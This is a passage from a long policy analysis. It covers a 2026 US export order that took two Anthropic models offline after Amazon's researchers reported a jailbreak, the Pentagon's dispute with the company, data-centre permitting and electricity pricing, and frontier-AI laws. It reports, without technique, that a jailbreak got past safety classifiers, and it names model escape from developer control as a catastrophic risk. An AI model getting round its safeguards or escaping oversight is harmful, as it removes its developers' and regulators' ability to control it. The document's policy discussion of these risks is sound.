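If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have, and blocking it prevented very little harm. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat the tests. Officials might still have feared that another trick would unlock something worse. Anthropic said it had set the safeguards to block many harmless requests as a margin around the dangerous ones, and that Amazon's researchers had got through only requests in that margin. It also said no tester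 had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. During the shutdown, officials published no evidence of a more serious bypass.

### Amazon's role

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Seay and Mangulabnan report that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Anthropic confirms that the order followed a report by Amazon's researchers.

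Amazon is partly a rival because it develops its own AI models, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. A shutdown cost Amazon money as both an investor and a seller, which makes it a poor example of a company using the government to cripple a competitor. People familiar with Amazon told Fortune that Jassy had raised the matter on a call about something else, that White House officials had referred him to Bessent, and that he had said he was worried about every developer's most capable models. These sources may want to make Amazon look good, but their account fits Amazon's financial interests.

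Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it doesn't name, called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. A direct competitor with no stake in Anthropic would have had a much clearer motive.

Whatever Jassy intended, his call shows how quickly a well-connected company can get the government to act. The order came about a day after he spoke with Bessent. A rival could use the same route to get a competitor's product withdrawn. It would be less tempted to if officials had to run the same test on every comparable model, because its own model might fail too.

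### What ended the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The settlement therefore continued to disrupt users' legitimate work after the models returned.

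Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It would give official testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry. Some of this continued work already under way, and it isn't public how much of the rest was demanded by officials. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. No law requires a developer to get such approval.

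The Commerce Department's own testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement covered the old safeguards, the case for the shutdown looks even weaker.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal scores how much a jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. A published scale would give officials a better basis for acting than an alarming call. But four of the largest companies in the industry are writing it, and AT&T's protective couplers showed that an incumbent can use technical conditions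 to hold back competitors. A smaller developer may not be able to afford measures such as the round-the-clock monitoring that Anthropic is setting up.

### What the shutdown cost

Customers had Fable 5 for three and a half days and then lost it for about eighteen days. If a model stays competitive for six months, the outage took up about a tenth of its useful life. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", though many of them had probably not tried it before it went offline. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so for most customers the harm was only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, plus the trouble of switching.

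The organisations that used Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software may have lost more, since Anthropic says no other model is as good at this. Some American organisations regained access after two weeks, but others, including foreign partners, were still waiting on 30 June. Nobody has shown how many flaws went unrepaired in the meantime, or whether the shutdown prevented any attacks.

Anthropic's own losses aren't public either. It named the order as a business risk in the prospectus for its share sale, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for lost revenue.

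The order may also have made foreign customers less willing to rely on American models. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers towards non-American alternatives, even inferior ones. A bank in Frankfurt that lost a model overnight has good reason to keep a non-American one in reserve. But Reinsch is just as sceptical of the companies, because he thinks no technical fix is permanent.

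On the evening of 12 June, officials couldn't be sure how far the jailbreak reached, and a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid can't be undone. A pause of a few days to find out would have been reasonable. But the most useful test, checking whether weaker models could do the same, was quick, and Anthropic already had a preliminary result that evening. Unless officials knew of something worse, an eighteen-day pause looks like over-restriction.

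### Criteria, notice, evidence and appeal

The government had not published any criteria for when a model is too dangerous to stay on the market. An official said that Mythos had passed a bar, but other developers didn't know where that bar was. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether he had tested other models against it, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that worry it, so that every developer would know them in advance.

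Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic got. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. An official said the government had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Even by the official's account, Anthropic had less than a day's notice. It had told the government about the launch several times beforehand, and a source close to the company said nobody had objected.

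Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company worked out for itself which report they were relying on. Kessler said the Commerce Department's testing centre was responsible for assessing such risks, but he described no test it had run before the order. He also said the Defense, State and Energy departments, which can review an ordinary chip licence, didn't have to approve a letter of this kind. If those departments had reviewed the letter, they might have asked the questions that the members of Congress asked a week later.

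Anthropic could hardly appeal, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual statute for challenging agencies in court. Instead, a customer sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a judge on 23 June to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, so the court had much less reason to decide whether it was lawful. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the officials who had blocked them, and a developer in that position will agree to many things that no law requires.

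Anthropic doesn't object to the government having the power to block models. A few days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power over models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The FDA, despite its delays, applies a legal standard and tells a company why it has refused a drug.

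### The voluntary review

On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials would look for national security risks and help choose trusted partners for early access.

The shutdown made the executive order's review procedure much less voluntary. According to Seay and Mangulabnan, Kessler told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to hold back the models of a developer that ignores the procedure. By late June, another developer had limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, Mayer Brown notes. Cooperating doesn't guarantee that a model will stay online, either. Both the US and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release,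 according to CEPA, a think tank that criticised the order. Developers would have a better reason to submit their models if officials needed new and serious evidence to reverse a favourable review.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check whether officials treat developers equally. The framework reportedly exempts cheaper open models, whose weights anyone can download. This would spare small developers a month's delay, but it would also cover models that nobody can recall after release. The exemption makes sense only while cheap models are much less capable than expensive ones, and falling training costs make that harder to rely on.

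### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court when the June order arrived. The department had signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and that they would never hold a veto over his department.

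On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk, or to use emergency powers to force it to provide its models without the restrictions. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The label is meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the armed forces, and the government had never used it on an American company.

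Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about designations made under two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before the designation. In support, she noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, most of which it later backed away from, and that it kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic right after calling the company a danger. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic so broadly.

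On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation, two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unsettled contract could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge said that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the sort of risk the law covers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision.

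The evidence that the June order was retaliation is much weaker than in the Pentagon case, where the president and Hegseth attacked the company's views in public. Hegseth did celebrate the order, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But a different department issued the order, officials had separate worries about Mythos, and they lifted it within three weeks, which they need not have done if the aim was to punish.

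Neither action fits the usual meaning of capture, since no industry clearly steered them. They are closer to political pressure on a single company, though competitors can gain from that too. Anthropic warned in its filing for investors that its position on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning proves little. But Anthropic had publicised how dangerous Mythos could be and had told the government about Fable in advance, and a developer that kept quiet might have attracted less attention. Officials depend on developers for much of what they know about new models, and they will learn less if developers think candour gets a model shut down.

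## Permits and power for data centres

Federal officials issued the chip licences and the June order on Anthropic's models, but a data centre depends mostly on state and local bodies, such as the local council, the water supplier, the electric utility and the state commission that regulates the utility. Some critics say that towns refuse useful projects, while others say that state commissions let technology companies pass their electricity costs on to everyone else.

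### The permissions a large site needs

A city, county or township decides through its zoning rules whether a data centre may be built on a piece of land, and it can set conditions, such as limits on noise. State environmental agencies issue other permits, such as those for exhaust from backup generators. If the site uses water for cooling, the local supplier has to agree to provide it.

A data centre needs two more approvals for its electricity. The utility, sometimes together with the regional grid operator, studies whether its lines can carry the extra load and what it would have to build first. The state's public utility commission then approves the price. Most customers pay a tariff, which is a standard price and set of terms for everyone in a class, such as households. A very large customer can negotiate a special contract, which usually needs the commission's approval too. FERC, the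 federal energy regulator, oversees interstate transmission, and state commissions have to let utilities recover the cost of that transmission from their customers.

*Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) explains how a state commission sets a utility's prices. The commission decides how much the utility may collect in total, which covers its running costs plus a profit on its investments. It then divides that total among classes of customers, roughly by what each class costs to serve. A utility therefore earns more by building more, and other customers may have to cover any costs that a data centre doesn't pay. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in ten.

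### Bans, pauses and conditions

On 3 November 2026, voters chose restrictions or bans in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (about 20,000 H100 chips), and five others banned all data centres. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the votes in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory.

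Opposition extends beyond the places that voted. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Hendrix (2026) reports in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* that a CBS exit poll found substantial majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed to having one in their own community. These opponents leaned towards Democratic candidates, and in September President Trump had blamed Democrats for the rising concern. But he won Ohio by 11 points in 2024, so the 71% must include many of his voters.

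In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause on certain state environmental permits for new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The pause will last while the state studies their effects and writes new rules. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect to the grid, but regulators let the connection process continue during the audit. His successor, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, may go further. She had urged Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

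California imposed conditions on data centres instead of a moratorium. On 21 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven laws on them (Xinhua, *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules*, 2026). Data centres must pay for the grid and water upgrades they require, and proposed ones must tell local governments and water suppliers how much water they expect to use. Data centres can't get a blanket exemption from environmental review, but projects that meet state standards can get faster treatment in court. A year earlier, the legislature had reduced a bill against cost-shifting to a study, and Newsom had vetoed a requirement to report water use (Mayer Brown, 2025).

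*Calif. legislature sends data center bills to governor* (Miller, 2026) reports that technology and business groups objected that the new laws single out data centres and could discourage building. Making a project pay for its own grid connection isn't over-restriction, even if the project then fails, because the public is probably better off without a project that can't cover costs it alone causes. The environmental reviews carry a bigger risk of over-restriction, because opponents can use them to delay a project that would cover those costs.

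### How much has been blocked, and by what

The best-known counts come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the security company 10a Labs. It found that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 alone, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed. These figures are more than a year old, and they overstate the loss because they count the full announced price of each project. A company that builds in the next county instead loses some time and perhaps a better site, but it still gets a data centre. The November ballot measures mostly set general rules, so nobody can yet say how much capacity they will stop.

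The queues for grid connections are an even worse guide, because much of the capacity in them will never be built. Martin and Peskoe report that the Texas utility Oncor announced 82 gigawatts of potential data-centre demand, as much as the entire Texas market used at its peak in 2024. Developers often ask several utilities about the same project to see which can serve it first, and utilities like to show investors large numbers.

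Many real projects are waiting for equipment or power, which faster zoning decisions would not provide. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about 128 weeks. PJM, the largest US grid operator, pays power plants in advance to be available. Its auction of these commitments for 2027/2028 fell 6,600 megawatts short of what it needed for reliability, according to Certrec.

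Suppose a data centre needs local permits, which take twelve months, and a grid connection, which takes nine months of study followed by three years to build new lines. If the company starts the permits and the study at the same time, the site can switch on after 45 months. If the town issued the permits in six months instead of twelve, the site would still have to wait 45 months for the grid connection. Cutting the study to three months would bring the opening forward by six months, or 13%.

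Permit delays will matter more as grid connections get faster. If the grid operator lets a data centre connect early in return for using less power when the grid is strained, the company could open once it had its permits and a finished building. A town that is slow to issue those permits might then delay the opening. An outright refusal already matters, because new transmission can't make up for it.

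### The residents' case

Residents have good reasons to object to data centres. A large one can need a lot of water, its cooling systems and generators make noise, and new power lines need land. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers have fought over such issues for years. These harms must be weighed against the benefits, so a refusal isn't over-restriction just because the data centre would have been useful.

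A town can serve its own interests by refusing a data centre and still leave the country worse off, because most of the people who would use the data centre live elsewhere. Suppose a project is worth $50 million before tax to its owner and users, does $15 million of harm to its neighbours and pays the town $10 million in taxes. The town would be $5 million worse off, so it refuses, and society loses a net gain of $35 million. If the company paid the town $20 million instead, the town would gain $5 million and the owner and users would keep $30 million. The neighbours are a compact group with a lot at stake, while the users are scattered, like the consumers in Stigler's account of oil quotas.

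Some states have made this bargain harder by giving up tax revenue that could have helped compensate the neighbours. Ruddock, who works for an advocacy group critical of the technology industry, cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion.

One town's refusal does little harm if a similar town nearby says yes, but companies have fewer places to build when nearly every town that votes says no, as in November. Flat bans are also crude, since a limit of 25 megawatts excludes a quiet data centre that recycles its water along with a noisy one that doesn't. Published limits on noise and water use would address the neighbours' complaints more directly, but residents would have to trust someone to enforce them.

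### Contracts that other customers can't read

Martin and Peskoe, at Harvard Law School, make the main case that state utility commissions fail in the other direction, by approving contracts with data centres too easily. They reviewed nearly 50 commission proceedings about electricity prices for data centres, 40 of them on special contracts. Utilities compete for data centres, so a utility may offer one a low price. It tells the commission that the price covers the full cost of service and asks to keep the contract secret, which the commission usually allows. Few outsiders take part, since they can't see the terms and the effect on any one household's bill is small. The commission then often approves the contract in a brief order with little analysis. If the price proves too low, the utility can ask to recover the shortfall from its other customers in its next general price review.

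Part of the problem is that the regulator depends on the firm for its information, as Laffont and Tirole described. Martin and Peskoe cite a federal audit which found that the utility FirstEnergy had labelled lobbying expenses linked to political corruption as ordinary costs and charged them to customers. Routine price reviews had missed this. Commissioners also face political pressure, because the governor may already have announced the data centre and its developer can threaten to build in another state.

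The best evidence of intent comes from outside the data-centre business. Duke Energy gave a large customer a discount worth $325 million to stop a more efficient competitor from winning that customer's business. Internal documents, which became public only because the competitor sued, showed a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to Duke's other customers. The case shows that a utility can have both the motive and the means to shift costs in this way, but not how often utilities do so for data centres.

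By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the charge of capture is plausible but unproved. Martin and Peskoe show a repeated pattern of lenient review and explain why the industry would want it. They don't show how much other customers lost, and they say that checking a utility's figures is "all but impossible". This secrecy makes capture as hard to rule out as to prove. In some states, the commission isn't the body to blame. Kansas law lets its commission approve a special price for the sake of jobs and tax revenue, and Mississippi has taken away its commission's power to review data-centre contracts.

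Ordinary cost-sharing rules can also make households pay, without any secret contract. In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission lines, partly because of data centres in Virginia and partly because old power plants were closing. It assigned about 10% of the cost to utilities in Maryland, where households pay about 66% of transmission costs on average. That comes to

$5 billion × 0.10 × 0.66 ≈ $330 million

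for Maryland households, before financing costs and profit. They do get something for it, since new lines make the whole grid more reliable. But regulators designed the rules for lines that serve the general public, and a few very large customers now account for much of the need.

Data centres can also lower their share of grid costs by using less power when demand peaks. Suppose customers split $100 million of annual grid costs according to their demand in the busiest hour, when total demand is 1,000 megawatts and one data centre uses 100. The data centre owes $10 million. If it halves its use for that hour, it owes about $5.3 million and the other customers pay about $4.7 million more. The lower peak may save everyone money later by avoiding new lines, but it doesn't reduce the cost of lines already built.

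### The utilities' reply and later decisions

Utilities answer that large customers can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year to supply 10 million megawatt-hours, an average of $100 per megawatt-hour, and a data centre buys 2 million more. The average falls to about $96 if serving the data centre costs an extra $150 million, but rises to about $108 if it costs an extra $300 million. The break-even point is $200 million, so whether other customers' bills fall depends on how much new equipment the data centre needs.

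The evidence up to 2024 partly supports the utilities. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that data centres there were paying the full cost of their service. But they also expected further growth to raise everyone's bills, and in PJM it already has. The region's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion, roughly half the cost of three successive capacity auctions, to existing and expected data centres. That increase came from demand growing faster than supply, and commissions could not have prevented it by examining every contract carefully.

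Some commissions have since become stricter. In July 2025 the Ohio commission approved a tariff under which the utility AEP Ohio charges new data centres for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to twelve years. The Virginia commission followed in November 2025 with similar minimum payments and 14-year contracts for Dominion Energy's largest customers. These tariffs are public and apply to a whole class of customers, which is close to what Martin and Peskoe recommended. The Ohio commission acted over the objections of data-centre companies, so it would be wrong to say that these companies have captured utility commissions in general.

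The tariff also showed how much of the demand was speculative. AEP Ohio had reported interest in 30 gigawatts of new data centres, but requests fell to about 13 gigawatts once developers had to commit money. Some of the missing projects may have been good ones whose developers couldn't afford the commitment.

Utilities don't always favour data centres. *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a developer, PowerHouse Hillwood, accused the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly power to quash a project. In a separate dispute, Microsoft argued that agreements for its planned data centres in Wisconsin failed to protect other customers. Both are claims by interested parties. If the Illinois claim is true, the developer is worse off than a company turned away by a cloud provider, because it can't switch utilities without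 moving the site.

### Federal rules for large customers

States have traditionally decided how large customers connect to the grid. In October 2025 the energy secretary told FERC to consider federal rules for customers of 20 megawatts or more that connect directly to the interstate transmission system. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties. In June 2026 it stopped short of what the administration wanted and declined to claim new powers over these connections (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). It ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their existing rules or propose better ones.

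White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* reports that FERC wants grid studies for customers of 50 megawatts or more to take 60 to 90 days, compared with about nine months in some regions now. Applicants would have to disclose similar requests elsewhere and guarantee a minimum payment, so that other customers don't have to pay for a data centre that never opens. Grid operators would have to offer early, interruptible service while they build upgrades. They would also limit how far a data centre can cut its transmission charges by counting its own generators against its demand.

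These orders address both delay and cost-shifting, which makes them hard to describe as a favour to either side. But FERC controls only the charges between utilities. State commissions still decide how much of those charges each household pays, so a state that keeps its old formula can undo much of the protection against cost-shifting.

The details are still unsettled. Howland reports that FERC rejected most of PJM's plan in October, partly because it might be discriminatory, and that PJM's November proposal would study new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review. That is at least four times as long as FERC's target for a study of customers alone.

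### Who gains when building gets harder

Bans on new data centres make existing ones more valuable. Companies that already have capacity can charge more for it or use it for their own models, while a newcomer has to rent from them or look for a site elsewhere. Requiring financial guarantees can also favour established companies. If a utility asks for $100 million in security, an established company might get a bank guarantee for 1% a year, or $1 million, while a new one might have to borrow the cash at 12%, or $12 million. Pillsbury expects California's special tariffs may help "credible, well-capitalized projects", partly by clearing speculative requests out of the queue.

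There is little sign that established companies wanted these restrictions. Amazon and other large technology companies have fought stricter regulation of data centres, according to KALW's *Bills to regulate data farms approved before legislative session ends* (2026). These companies have the most capacity but also the largest building plans. Microsoft alone said it would spend $80 billion on data centres in 2025. A ban that raises the value of their existing data centres also stops them from building new ones, and in a market growing this fast, the loss could easily exceed the gain.

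It is therefore reasonable to infer from how the rules work that they give incumbents an advantage. Measuring it would require comparing rents and newcomers' share of new capacity in places with and without restrictions, before and after they took effect. Most of the restrictions are too recent for that. The bans may protect incumbents even though the voters behind them were angry with those companies and worried about their own bills and water.

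## Bills and laws for developers of frontier models

The Commerce Department used export law to shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026 because Congress had passed no law on when a model is too dangerous to use. California and the European Union already have laws for developers of the most capable models, and two proposals for a federal law have circulated in Washington. Some start-ups and investors say such rules protect the largest developers from competition. Safety advocates worry instead that the largest developers are weakening the rules.

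### California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. These developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

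Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. For example, a model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Every three months, these developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

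SB 53 mostly makes developers disclose what they do and keep promises they wrote themselves. It doesn't require an audit or official approval, and it gives the state no power to block a model. The penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) covers only larger developers and allows at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of them. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

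The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

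*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes how EU lawmakers added these duties to a half-finished law after the release of ChatGPT surprised them. Enforcement of the Act as a whole has been slow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that only three of the 27 member states had named both of their national authorities by early 2025. This delay matters less for general-purpose models, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for them. Its power to fine their developers was due to start only in August 2026, so there is little record of enforcement to judge.

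### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as referred to two House committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's 10²⁶ threshold and most of its definition of catastrophic risk, to which it adds help with cyber weapons. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents, including theft of model weights, within 72 hours.

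A "large" developer is one that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would need a framework that meets federal minimum standards and would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows that framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a federally licensed evaluator to report at least every six months on whether the framework is good enough.

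Under the bill's unusual definition, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This is essentially the comparison between (1 − p)B and pH from the discussion of why regulators refuse too much, and a developer could cite it in response to an evaluator who counted only harm. But nobody can reliably estimate p for a frontier model, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree.

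The bill would require the larger developers to register, but they wouldn't need approval to release a model, so releases couldn't ordinarily face the long waits of drug approval. The bill restricts releases mainly through emergency orders, which the commerce secretary could issue against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The secretary could issue an emergency order based on a preliminary judgment, and without notice if the danger was too urgent. The order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to tell Congress within three days. The developer could ask for a hearing, see the information the secretary relied on, and expect a decision within 30 days. Anthropic had none of these rights in June. However, courts could review the preliminary order only on constitutional grounds, and it could last up to 45 days, or 37 if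 the developer asked for a hearing immediately. An 18-day shutdown like the one in June could therefore end before a judge looked at the evidence.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's best argument, that weaker AI models could find the same flaws, would have counted under the bill. The bill excludes information that people can already get from "a source other than a foundation model", and those weaker models are foundation models too.

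The secretary's order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as foreigners' access to American technology, might still try to use export law.

In return, states could no longer impose their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. That would displace most of SB 53. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. An earlier draft from June went further, with a three-year limit on state laws about developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought that draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged it worse than nothing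 because it overrode so much state law. The July bill's limits on state law cover narrower subjects but have no end date.

### Who falls under each threshold

The table applies the rules to six invented developers. The last four have each trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and all six offer their models in Europe.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that fine-tunes another company's open model with 10²³ operations | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing |
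| Company that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, $20 million annual revenue | Nothing | Nothing | Systemic-risk duties |
| Laboratory with no revenue, $2 billion spent on AI in three years | Basic reports | Basic reports | Systemic-risk duties |
| The same laboratory with $100 million annual revenue | Basic reports | Framework and yearly audit | Systemic-risk duties |
| Developer with $1 billion annual revenue, $8 billion spent in three years | Framework | Framework and yearly audit | Systemic-risk duties |
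| Developer with $10 billion annual revenue, $20 billion spent in three years | Framework | Framework, yearly audit and licensed evaluator | Systemic-risk duties |

The third row shows a gap in both American texts. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had nothing to sell would escape the heavier duties, however capable its model was. Revenue is a measure of whether a company can afford compliance, but a poor one for companies funded by investors.

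The compute threshold can miss capable models as well. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter (one of the learned numbers in a model) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 used about 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. V3 was the basis for DeepSeek's highly capable R1, yet none of these rules would have applied their frontier duties to V3 on compute alone. (The EU can also designate a smaller model by decision.)

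The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers from an agency that wants more power, but the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a future model as dangerous as today's could drop below the threshold, and only Congress could bring it back under the law. California's technology department will recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027 and can suggest moving them in either direction.

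### What compliance might cost

Most published estimates of compliance costs concern AI rules other than those for frontier developers. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company making "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. At the upper end, the first-year cost of about €400,000 would be 20% of revenue for a start-up with €2 million in sales but less than 0.1% for a company with €500 million.

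Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities costs more than keeping good records. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year on its framework, tests and reports, more than ten times the European figure. That would be 1% of revenue for a developer at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

The FRONTIER Act's lower tier starts at average revenue of about $17 million a year, so the same $5 million in compliance costs could take 30% of revenue for a developer at that threshold. But that developer would also be spending at least $333 million a year on AI, and compliance would add only 1.5% to that. For a developer at the bottom of the "very large" tier, even $50 million a year would be about 3% of revenue and 1.5% of AI spending. In both tiers, compliance costs look small compared with the cost of chips.

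Fines could matter more than routine costs. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million. State laws cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*, which compared them with the June draft. A young company facing an unclear rule might spend heavily on lawyers or delay a release to avoid such a fine.

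### The case that safety rules shut out start-ups and open models

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, has argued since 2023 that licensing AI models would entrench the companies able to get a licence and would threaten open-source developers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 a month earlier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

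The text of SB 53 supports Amodei's side of this argument. Most of the start-ups Sacks was defending build products on other companies' models, and the law places no requirements on them. The few that train a model above 10²⁶ operations must file a short report and incident notices until their revenue reaches the higher threshold. Stigler's theory predicts that incumbents will seek barriers to entry, but these requirements seem too light to be a barrier worth seeking.

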